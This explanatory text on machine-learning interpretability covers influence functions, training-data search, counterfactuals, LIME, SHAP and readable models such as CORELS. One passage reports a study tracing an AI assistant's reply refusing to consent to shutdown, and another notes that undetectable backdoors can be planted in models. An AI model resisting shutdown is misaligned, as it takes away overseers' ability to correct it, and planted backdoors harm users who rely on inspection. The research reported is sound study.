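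With a model's weights, researchers can examine what happens inside it, even without the training data. Landay goes too far when he suggests that without the data they can only watch a finished system from the outside and guess. They can test whether a model rates identical job applications differently when the names change, and the weights and the input are enough, in principle, to work out how it arrived at each rating. But Landay is right that they can't trace the difference to its origin, because they need the training data to find out why the model has those weights.

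### Estimating the influence of a training example

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find the examples that led a model to produce a certain output. One approach uses influence functions, which come from statistics. They estimate how the output would change if the training data had included one more copy of a given example:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and z for the training example. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that example, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

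1. ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the model worse at predicting z. The minus sign reverses it, since training makes the model better.
2. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data rises as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse allows a large movement where the other examples hardly constrain the weights, and only a small one where they hold them firmly in place.
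3. ∇f(θ) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output.

With N training examples, the estimated effect of one extra copy is the influence divided by N.

Suppose a bank's model learns only one number, the average delay in repayment, and that 100 past records average 10 days. The bank wants to estimate how much the prediction would change if it added a record with a delay of 111 days. If the loss is half the squared error, H equals 1 and the influence is 111 − 10 = 101. Dividing by 100, the number of past records, gives a predicted rise of 1.01 days. Retraining on all 101 records raises the average to 11 days, so the true effect is exactly one day.

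The method is much less reliable for a large neural network. For 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to compute. The method also assumes that training ends at a single best set of weights, but in practice many sets are equally good, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, nevertheless applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating H. Roughly, they estimated how the finished model would change if one example counted for more while the model stayed close to its current weights and outputs. This quantity is more modest than the original one, and it differs from the effect of leaving the example out of training from the start.

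In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, appears lonely and wants the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers concluded that such role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

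They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so a typical output did not come from memorising a handful of them. A passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

These results are suggestive, but they don't identify the cause of the assistant's reply. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed more influential passages. The assistant had also been fine-tuned, but their calculations covered only the model before fine-tuning.

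Li, Zhao and colleagues later tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They blame the method's approximations and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had settled on stable weights. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight.

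### Searching the training data for matching text

A simpler approach is to search for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares an Olmo model's answer with the model's entire training data. For the OLMo 2 32B chat model, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, extending each one as far as the match holds.
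2. It keeps the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, which favours long and unusual ones. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their tests, leaves 23.
3. For each stretch it retrieves up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation.

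Scanning trillions of tokens would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The tool can then go straight to the nearest match, as a reader does with a word in a dictionary. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues give three examples. A user can check the model's claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair by opening the web pages in its training data that contain that phrase. The line "I'm going on an adventure", from a story the model wrote in the style of Tolkien, also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When the model correctly solved a math competition problem, one line of its calculation exactly matched a line in its training data.

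A human expert rated the relevance of the retrieved documents from 0 to 3. The first document shown scored 1.90 on average, and the top five scored 1.43. Liu and colleagues later adjusted the tool with the help of an AI judge, which then gave 1.82 and 1.50. So the tool often finds something on the right subject, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true.

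A matching document may not have affected the model's output. If many web pages contain the sentence about the Space Needle, the model would probably have learned it without any particular one of them. The tool can also miss documents that did affect the output, because it looks only for identical wording. The passage about Hal shares few words with the assistant's refusal to be shut down, so the tool would probably miss it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. OLMoTrace could still match very short snippets after their variables were renamed, but in longer ones the new names broke up the match and the true source no longer came first.

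*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies TrackStar, a gradient-based method, to a model with 8 billion weights and compares it with ordinary text search. Text search was better at finding documents that state a fact, but those are not always the documents that influence the model's prediction of it. The two sets overlapped more as models improved. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses influence functions to trace reasoning to documents that show how to do something. The matching line in the competition answer may therefore matter less than many worked examples with different numbers.

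The direct way to test whether the document caused the output is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. For a large model, that means paying for a whole training run to answer one question, and the result could still mislead if near-copies of the document remained in the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a cheaper estimate based on checkpoints from an existing run, so outsiders can use the method only if the developer has published those checkpoints. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes explanation as the distinctive use of attribution, and proposes judging the methods by whether they help developers make better decisions about training.

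### Limits that remain with every weight in hand

Some explanations are hard to compute even for someone who has the complete model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no decision. For a loan application made up of such answers, their three main questions would be:

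- What is the smallest number of answers that the applicant would have to change to reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of her answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the form contains?
- If some answers are fixed, how many of the possible ways of filling in the others lead to approval?

In the table, "manageable" means that a known method always finishes in time that grows moderately with the model's size. "Hard" means that nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The terms in brackets are the technical names for each level of difficulty.

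| Question | Decision tree | Linear formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Manageable | Manageable | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | Hard (NP-complete) | Manageable | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of approvals | Manageable | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

A linear formula, like the bank's, adds a fixed amount for each answer. To find the fewest changes that would alter the decision, a program flips the answer that would move the score most, then the next, until the decision changes. This doesn't work for a neural network, where the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. In the worst case, a program may have to try more than a million billion combinations for a form with only 50 yes-or-no answers.

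People can still check some explanations that they can't easily find. If a bank tells an applicant that two changes would have got her the loan, anyone with the model can check this by running it once with those changes. That run won't show whether a single change would have been enough. A claim that three of her answers guaranteed the refusal is much harder to check in a neural network, because it covers every possible way of filling in the rest of the form.

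The results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simple models, but only for particular questions. As the table shows, decision trees and linear formulas each have a question that is hard for them too. Barceló and colleagues stress that they analysed the worst case. A program may find the answer quickly for the network a bank uses, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The researchers don't claim to have measured how well people understand a model.

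Researchers face similar obstacles when they look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this search and found that a large share are intractable. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported a proof that the task they studied stays hard even without many practical obstacles, and that approximation doesn't make it tractable. Researchers have responded by looking for narrower tasks they can solve reliably. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search for circuits with provable guarantees.

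These results concern networks that nobody designed to mislead an examiner. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a behaviour that no practical inspection will detect, even with full access to the weights.

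## Can a decision be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

Most people affected by a model's decisions never see its weights. An applicant refused by a bank can only change the figures on her form, resubmit it and see the result. Researchers have turned this kind of trial into several methods of explanation, called post-hoc because they explain a model that is already trained. These methods are reliable for some narrow questions, and they mislead mostly when someone mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to another.

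### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people a counterfactual explanation of every automated decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000, and that it would have accepted her if she earned £45,000. She can use this to look for errors, contest the decision or try again later, and she doesn't need to understand the model.

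A program can find such a statement by solving this problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's form, x′ is an altered form, f is the model's score and y′ is the score she needs. The first term grows as the altered form misses the target, and d measures how far the altered form is from the real one. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

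d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how far a typical person is from the middle value of an input. Dividing a change by the MAD makes the change count for less when people differ a lot on that input.

The refused applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, and the bank's formula (income − 2 × debt + 0.5) gives her −0.5 when she needs 0. Suppose both MADs are 1. With λ = 1, the search lowers her debt to 1.875 and stops at a score of −0.25, because any further cut would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing 0. With λ = 100, it gets within €12.50 of the exact answer, a debt of 1.75. An income of 3.5 would also bring approval, but it is twice as far away. If incomes vary more than debts, with MADs of 1.5 and 0.5, the income change becomes the smaller one. With both MADs at 1 again, measuring distance by adding up squared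 changes would lead to an income of 3.1 and a debt of 1.8, because two small changes then add up to less distance than one larger change. Wachter and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because it tends to alter few inputs, which makes the result easier to explain.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would bring the prediction to the average. With squared distances, the method gave meaningless values, such as a race of 0.3 when only 0 and 1 were defined. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it gave one student a grade average of −1.6. The better distance measure gave sensible answers. One white student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For both black students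 in the sample, the smallest change included changing their race to white.

That result is good evidence that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would have altered the prediction.

A counterfactual is easy to check, but Barceló and colleagues' results imply that, for a neural network, it is much harder to show that no smaller change would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues start their search for a counterfactual from several random points and keep the best answer. The search uses the model's gradients, so the bank can run it easily, but the applicant would have to find the change by trial and error.

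A counterfactual describes the model, and it can make poor advice. To raise her income, the applicant may have to change jobs, which would shorten her length of employment, and that may count against her in the model. Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat the inputs as independent, arguing that this suits someone checking her file for mistakes, since a typing error in one box doesn't alter the others. They also warn that the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original. For a photograph, the smallest change that reverses a model's answer is often a faint pattern that people can barely see, so it explains nothing to them.

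### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a model that sorts messages by topic, it works like this:

1. The program makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes some of the words at random from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
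3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a formula that adds a fixed amount for each word present. Errors on the most similar copies count most, and the formula may use only a limited number of words.
5. It shows the user those words and their amounts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

arg min over g: Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

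The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ lists which words each copy still contains. D is each copy's distance from the original message x, σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is, and Ω penalises formulas that are too long for people to read.

LIME is good at finding signs that a model may be relying on the wrong features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on test messages. The explanation of one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. A developer could not have detected this problem from the test score, but could confirm it by removing the headers and running the model again.

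The user has to choose σ, and the explanation can depend on it. In the credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, applicants lost points over their first few years at an address and regained them only much later. For an applicant who has been at her address for a year, a straight line fitted to stays of under three years slopes downwards, so staying longer seems to lower her score. A line fitted to stays of up to twenty years would probably slope upwards.

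Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple formula that fits if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and showing users the result. Some reasons can't appear in the explanation at all. For example, a list of important image patches won't reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's explanations are uncertain for several reasons that users shouldn't overlook.

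### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. The members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Input i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

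F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score one would expect from the model if one knew only the inputs in S. In practice the calculation amounts to the following:

1. Put the inputs in some order and start from the average score.
2. Reveal the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much each one moves the expected score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order.
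4. Average the movements for each input.

The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For a linear formula like the bank's, the order makes no difference if the inputs are independent. Each input's contribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average value. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 1.5, which gives a score of 1.5. The refused applicant's income contributes 1 × (3 − 4) = −1, and her debt contributes −2 × (2 − 1.5) = −1. These add up to −2, the whole drop from the average applicant's score of 1.5 to her score of −0.5.

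Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score in this additive form has three properties. First, the amounts add up to the difference between the score and the average score. Second, an absent input gets zero. Third, an input's amount doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. This proof is the main argument for SHAP over less systematic methods. They also point out that LIME's usual settings violate at least one of the properties.

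The proof doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with. If the bank compares her with a group whose average income is 3 and average debt is 1, the group's score is again 1.5, but her income gets 0 and her debt gets −2. Both calculations are correct, so one bank employee could truthfully tell her that income and debt mattered equally, and another could say that only her debt mattered.

Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation, because 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the groups and fits a formula much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the result approximates the Shapley values. Users can apply this to a language model by treating each document in its prompt as an input. They may have to run each group of documents several times, since chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt.

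The program also has to hide inputs from a model that requires a complete form. It usually does this by substituting other people's values, which assumes that the inputs are independent. If they aren't, some of the credit assigned to the inputs depends on how the model scores people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

### Two lenders with the same explanation

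Suppose a lenient lender refuses only applicants with both late payments and high debt, while a strict lender refuses anyone with either. Both lenders refuse an applicant who has both problems. The applicant asks each lender for the Shapley values of its decision, measured from a baseline applicant with neither problem, with a refusal counted as 1 and an approval as 0.

| | Lenient lender (refuses for both) | Strict lender (refuses for either) |
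|---|---|---|
| Reveal late payments, then debt | Debt gets 1 | Late payments get 1 |
| Reveal debt, then late payments | Late payments get 1 | Debt gets 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Result if she pays off the debt | Approval | Refusal |

The two explanations are identical, but paying off the debt alone would get her accepted only by the lenient lender. Counterfactual explanations would show her that the lenient lender would have accepted her if she had only one of the problems, and the strict lender only if she had neither.

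LIME's answer depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If LIME gives all four combinations of the two problems equal weight, it also assigns 0.5 to each problem at both lenders. If it gives most weight to the cases that differ from hers in one respect, both amounts approach 1 at the lenient lender and 0 at the strict one.

SHAP divides the credit equally between the two problems, which is the only fair division because they play interchangeable roles in each rule. But the applicant wanted to know what to do next, and a division of credit doesn't contain that information.

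### Why attributions fail as predictions

LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, methods that give each input a share of the credit for an output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's average score. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each input separately whenever the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the case, have both properties.

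The problem is easiest to see in a model with one input. Suppose the score depends only on income, the applicant scores −0.5 and the average score is 1.5. A complete method has to attribute −2 to income, which is the applicant's score minus the average. It gives −2 whether the score rises or falls as her income grows from 3 to 4, because the subtraction doesn't involve the slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that something similar holds for larger models. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising or falling. For each of them there is a model that behaves that way near the applicant, and the two models can have exactly the same attribution. The mathematical trick is to adjust how the models treat people unlike the applicant, since those people affect the baseline but not her neighbourhood. It follows that, for any rule by which a user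 might read the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling model as falling, and specificity that of recognising a rising model as rising. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination. An attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the input is irrelevant either. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers who inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry rules for cancer trials had no effect on patients' survival.

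The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a flexible class of models, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. The two lenders illustrate the problem but don't strictly fall under the theorem, because their inputs are yes or no. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attributions may work better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 cases. For each case, they varied an input by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change in output.

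SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On image data, no method clearly beat chance. All the methods correctly identify the effect of a change in a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for any smooth model if the change is small enough.

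They advise deciding what one wants to know and then testing it directly. For instance, one can test whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark by altering the watermark many times and watching the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of models that are sensitive to ten such pixels, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. That many runs is practical for many models. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together, so direct testing works best for someone who already has a specific suspicion. LIME can help find one, as it did with the message headers.

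### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They were bothered when the results differed on which inputs were most important, how the inputs ranked, or whether an input had helped or hurt. They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales.

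Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. One of their models used only seven inputs to predict the risk category that COMPAS, a scoring tool used in US criminal courts, had assigned to defendants. They compared how the methods ranked the inputs, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles. In most comparisons, fewer than a tenth of the top words had the same rank under both methods. On photographs, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between two of the gradient methods.

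The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the bank's formula, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt, so it ranks debt first. Shapley values measured from the average applicant rank the two equally. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the Shapley values describe how the applicant differs from other people. Both are accurate, and the choice between them depends on which the user needs.

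Practitioners often don't know which explanation to trust when two conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Many chose a method because of its theory or because its paper was more recent, and about as many chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor test, as the example of the huskies in the snow showed. Of the 14 people who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of settling them, and only two checked how well each explanation matched the model.

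*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would reduce some of the confusion for practitioners, but two methods that agree can still fail to answer the user's question, as happened with the two lenders.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Suppose a form asks for both monthly pay and annual income. A bank that trains its model twice may get one version that relies on monthly pay and another that relies on annual income, with nearly identical decisions. A ranking of the inputs by importance must then either change between versions or be unfaithful to one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A computer has verified the four-line proof, but this doesn't show whether a particular bank's inputs are correlated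 enough for the theorem to matter.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions and recommends giving credit to groups of inputs instead of to individual inputs. In the example, the bank would report one amount for "income" without dividing it between the two boxes on the form, and the applicant would lose no information she could have used.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

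Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the usefulness of post-hoc explanations depends on whether the parties' interests conflict. They accept these explanations for debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis, where everyone involved wants the system to work well. A data scientist debugging a model, for example, wants the most informative explanation available. They consider post-hoc explanations pointless or even harmful when interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

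The bank can change the explanation without lying, by choosing the method, the settings or the group of people with whom it compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person's result from one model and got markedly different charts. On a dataset of German credit applicants with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. With that many to choose from, a bank could mention the applicant's savings and omit her age.

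An organisation can also choose among models that make similar predictions but yield different explanations. In one test, a linear model and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of their predictions about diabetes. Their SHAP values differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. An organisation can also manipulate explanations outright by building a model for which the standard methods produce harmless-looking explanations.

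As a remedy, someone other than the bank could fix the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance. That would remove much of the bank's discretion, and Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers can rule out unreasonable methods and sometimes find good default settings. But they see no principled way to choose among the many plausible options that remain, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with. The bank would also still control the exact shape of the model.

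They also doubt that examiners gain much from testing the explanations. An examiner who can query the model can test its decisions directly, for example by changing only the applicant's age, and hardly needs the bank's explanation. Without that access, an examiner can at most check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. This argument is strong against attributions but weaker against a single counterfactual, which commits the bank to a definite claim. If the bank tells an applicant that a debt of €17,500 would lead to approval, the applicant can return with that debt and see whether it does.

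### Do explanations help people notice wrong decisions?

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who reads it. In encouraging early results, Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without machine learning expertise could use LIME to tell which of two models would work better in the real world. But those people were comparing models, and they could rely on what they already knew about which words relate to religion.

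Catching a single wrong prediction is harder. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. People may also misread a correct explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes the mistake a user could make with the two lenders, which is to look at an importance chart and conclude that raising an input would improve the outcome. The paper is based on interviews with only nine people, who looked for information in three explanations, including some that wasn't there. It can show how such misreadings arise but not how common they are.

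Counterfactuals may be easier to use when they give a range. A bank could tell the applicant that any debt up to €17,500 would lead to approval, instead of naming one qualifying amount. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares these ranges with single-point counterfactuals, importance scores and no explanation, and argues that the ranges help users. Participants estimated both the true answer and the AI's prediction. Measuring both matters because someone may learn to predict a model very well and still not notice when it is wrong.

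With language models, the explanations that people like best may do the most harm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how well people judged a model's answers when shown different kinds of explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, and found them helpful in 56.5 percent of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations written after the answer and independently of how the model had reached it. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. They trusted an answer less when they found its explanation unhelpful, and most of those answers were wrong.

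## Would a simpler, readable model remove the problem?

An organisation can avoid the weaknesses of after-the-fact explanations by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models whenever the stakes are high.

She writes that explanations of a complex model "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, and any other explanation misdescribes the model somewhere. A simple stand-in that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent.

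This inference holds for a second model that is supposed to reproduce the first, but many explanations are meant to do much less, and they can be incomplete without being wrong. If the bank tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of €17,500, that statement leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true and may be all she needs.

Rudin has two stronger arguments. The first is that a stand-in can match a model's outputs and still rely on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal courts, and their formula depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. Her second argument is that people often have to combine a score with facts the model lacks. For example, COMPAS doesn't consider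 how serious the current charge is. A judge who can't see the formula may not know this, and a counterfactual explanation wouldn't reveal it.

### Three rules against a secret score

The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a readable model could do as well. Their program, CORELS, searches for the best short list of if-then rules. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

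1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with the same record.

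In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, such lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 54 percent of the time in the version of the COMPAS data that *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) uses, where 45.5 percent of people reoffended.

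CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds them rule by rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best value that any continuation could reach. If that value is worse than the best complete list's so far, it discards all the continuations at once. When nothing remains to check, the program has proved that its list is the best one. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from the candidate rules, so a different type of model could still be more accurate.

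Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks get one entry in a hundred wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. For forms with only age, sex and prior offences, the share is about 3 percent.

COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for an argument against complex models, because the obstacle to understanding it is, in Burrell's terms, secrecy. As Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.

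People can criticise the rule list because they can read it. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and a defence lawyer can see this and object. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists don't describe causes and are unsuitable for making policy.

### How to read a decision from an additive model

Rule lists sort people into a few groups. A generalised additive model (GAM) can make finer distinctions and still show what each input contributes:

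score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve or a table that turns one input into points, and b is a fixed starting value. The bank's loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To read a decision, someone looks up the applicant's points on each chart, adds them up and compares the total with the threshold. The charts also show which changes would have reversed the decision.

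Rudin gives a simple example, a points system for predicting arrest within three years of release. A program chose both the inputs and the points. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. People aged 40 or over lose a point.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
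|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 3, which means a risk of 88.1 percent. At 30, with the same record, he would score 2, or 73.1 percent. One more point adds 23 percentage points of risk between scores of 1 and 2, but only 7 between 3 and 4. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, point out that calling this type of model interpretable assumes quite a lot of statistical knowledge.

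Additive models do worse when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, if debt predicts missed payments only among people who have paid late before, a single curve for debt can't be right for both groups. Developers can add a chart for the pair of inputs, but charts for three or more inputs soon become unreadable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also notes that generalized additive models lose accuracy on data in which such combinations matter most.

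### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the collection of these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime:

R(ε) = { h : L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε }

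L(h) is the error of model h on the data, and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right ε depends on the application. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular problem.

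Similarly accurate models can disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 90 of 100 applicants may make their mistakes on different people, and so disagree about up to 20. Whether one of those 20 gets a loan depends on which model the bank chose.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured this for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They trained points systems on past releases, collected 78 that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. The models disagreed about the rest mostly because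 those people were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo's models agreed much more than the theoretical minimum because they tended to be wrong about the same people. The models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's predicted risk because they had made progress in rehabilitation, which may have made the models more alike. Earlier studies of other data, including the COMPAS data, often found substantial disagreement.

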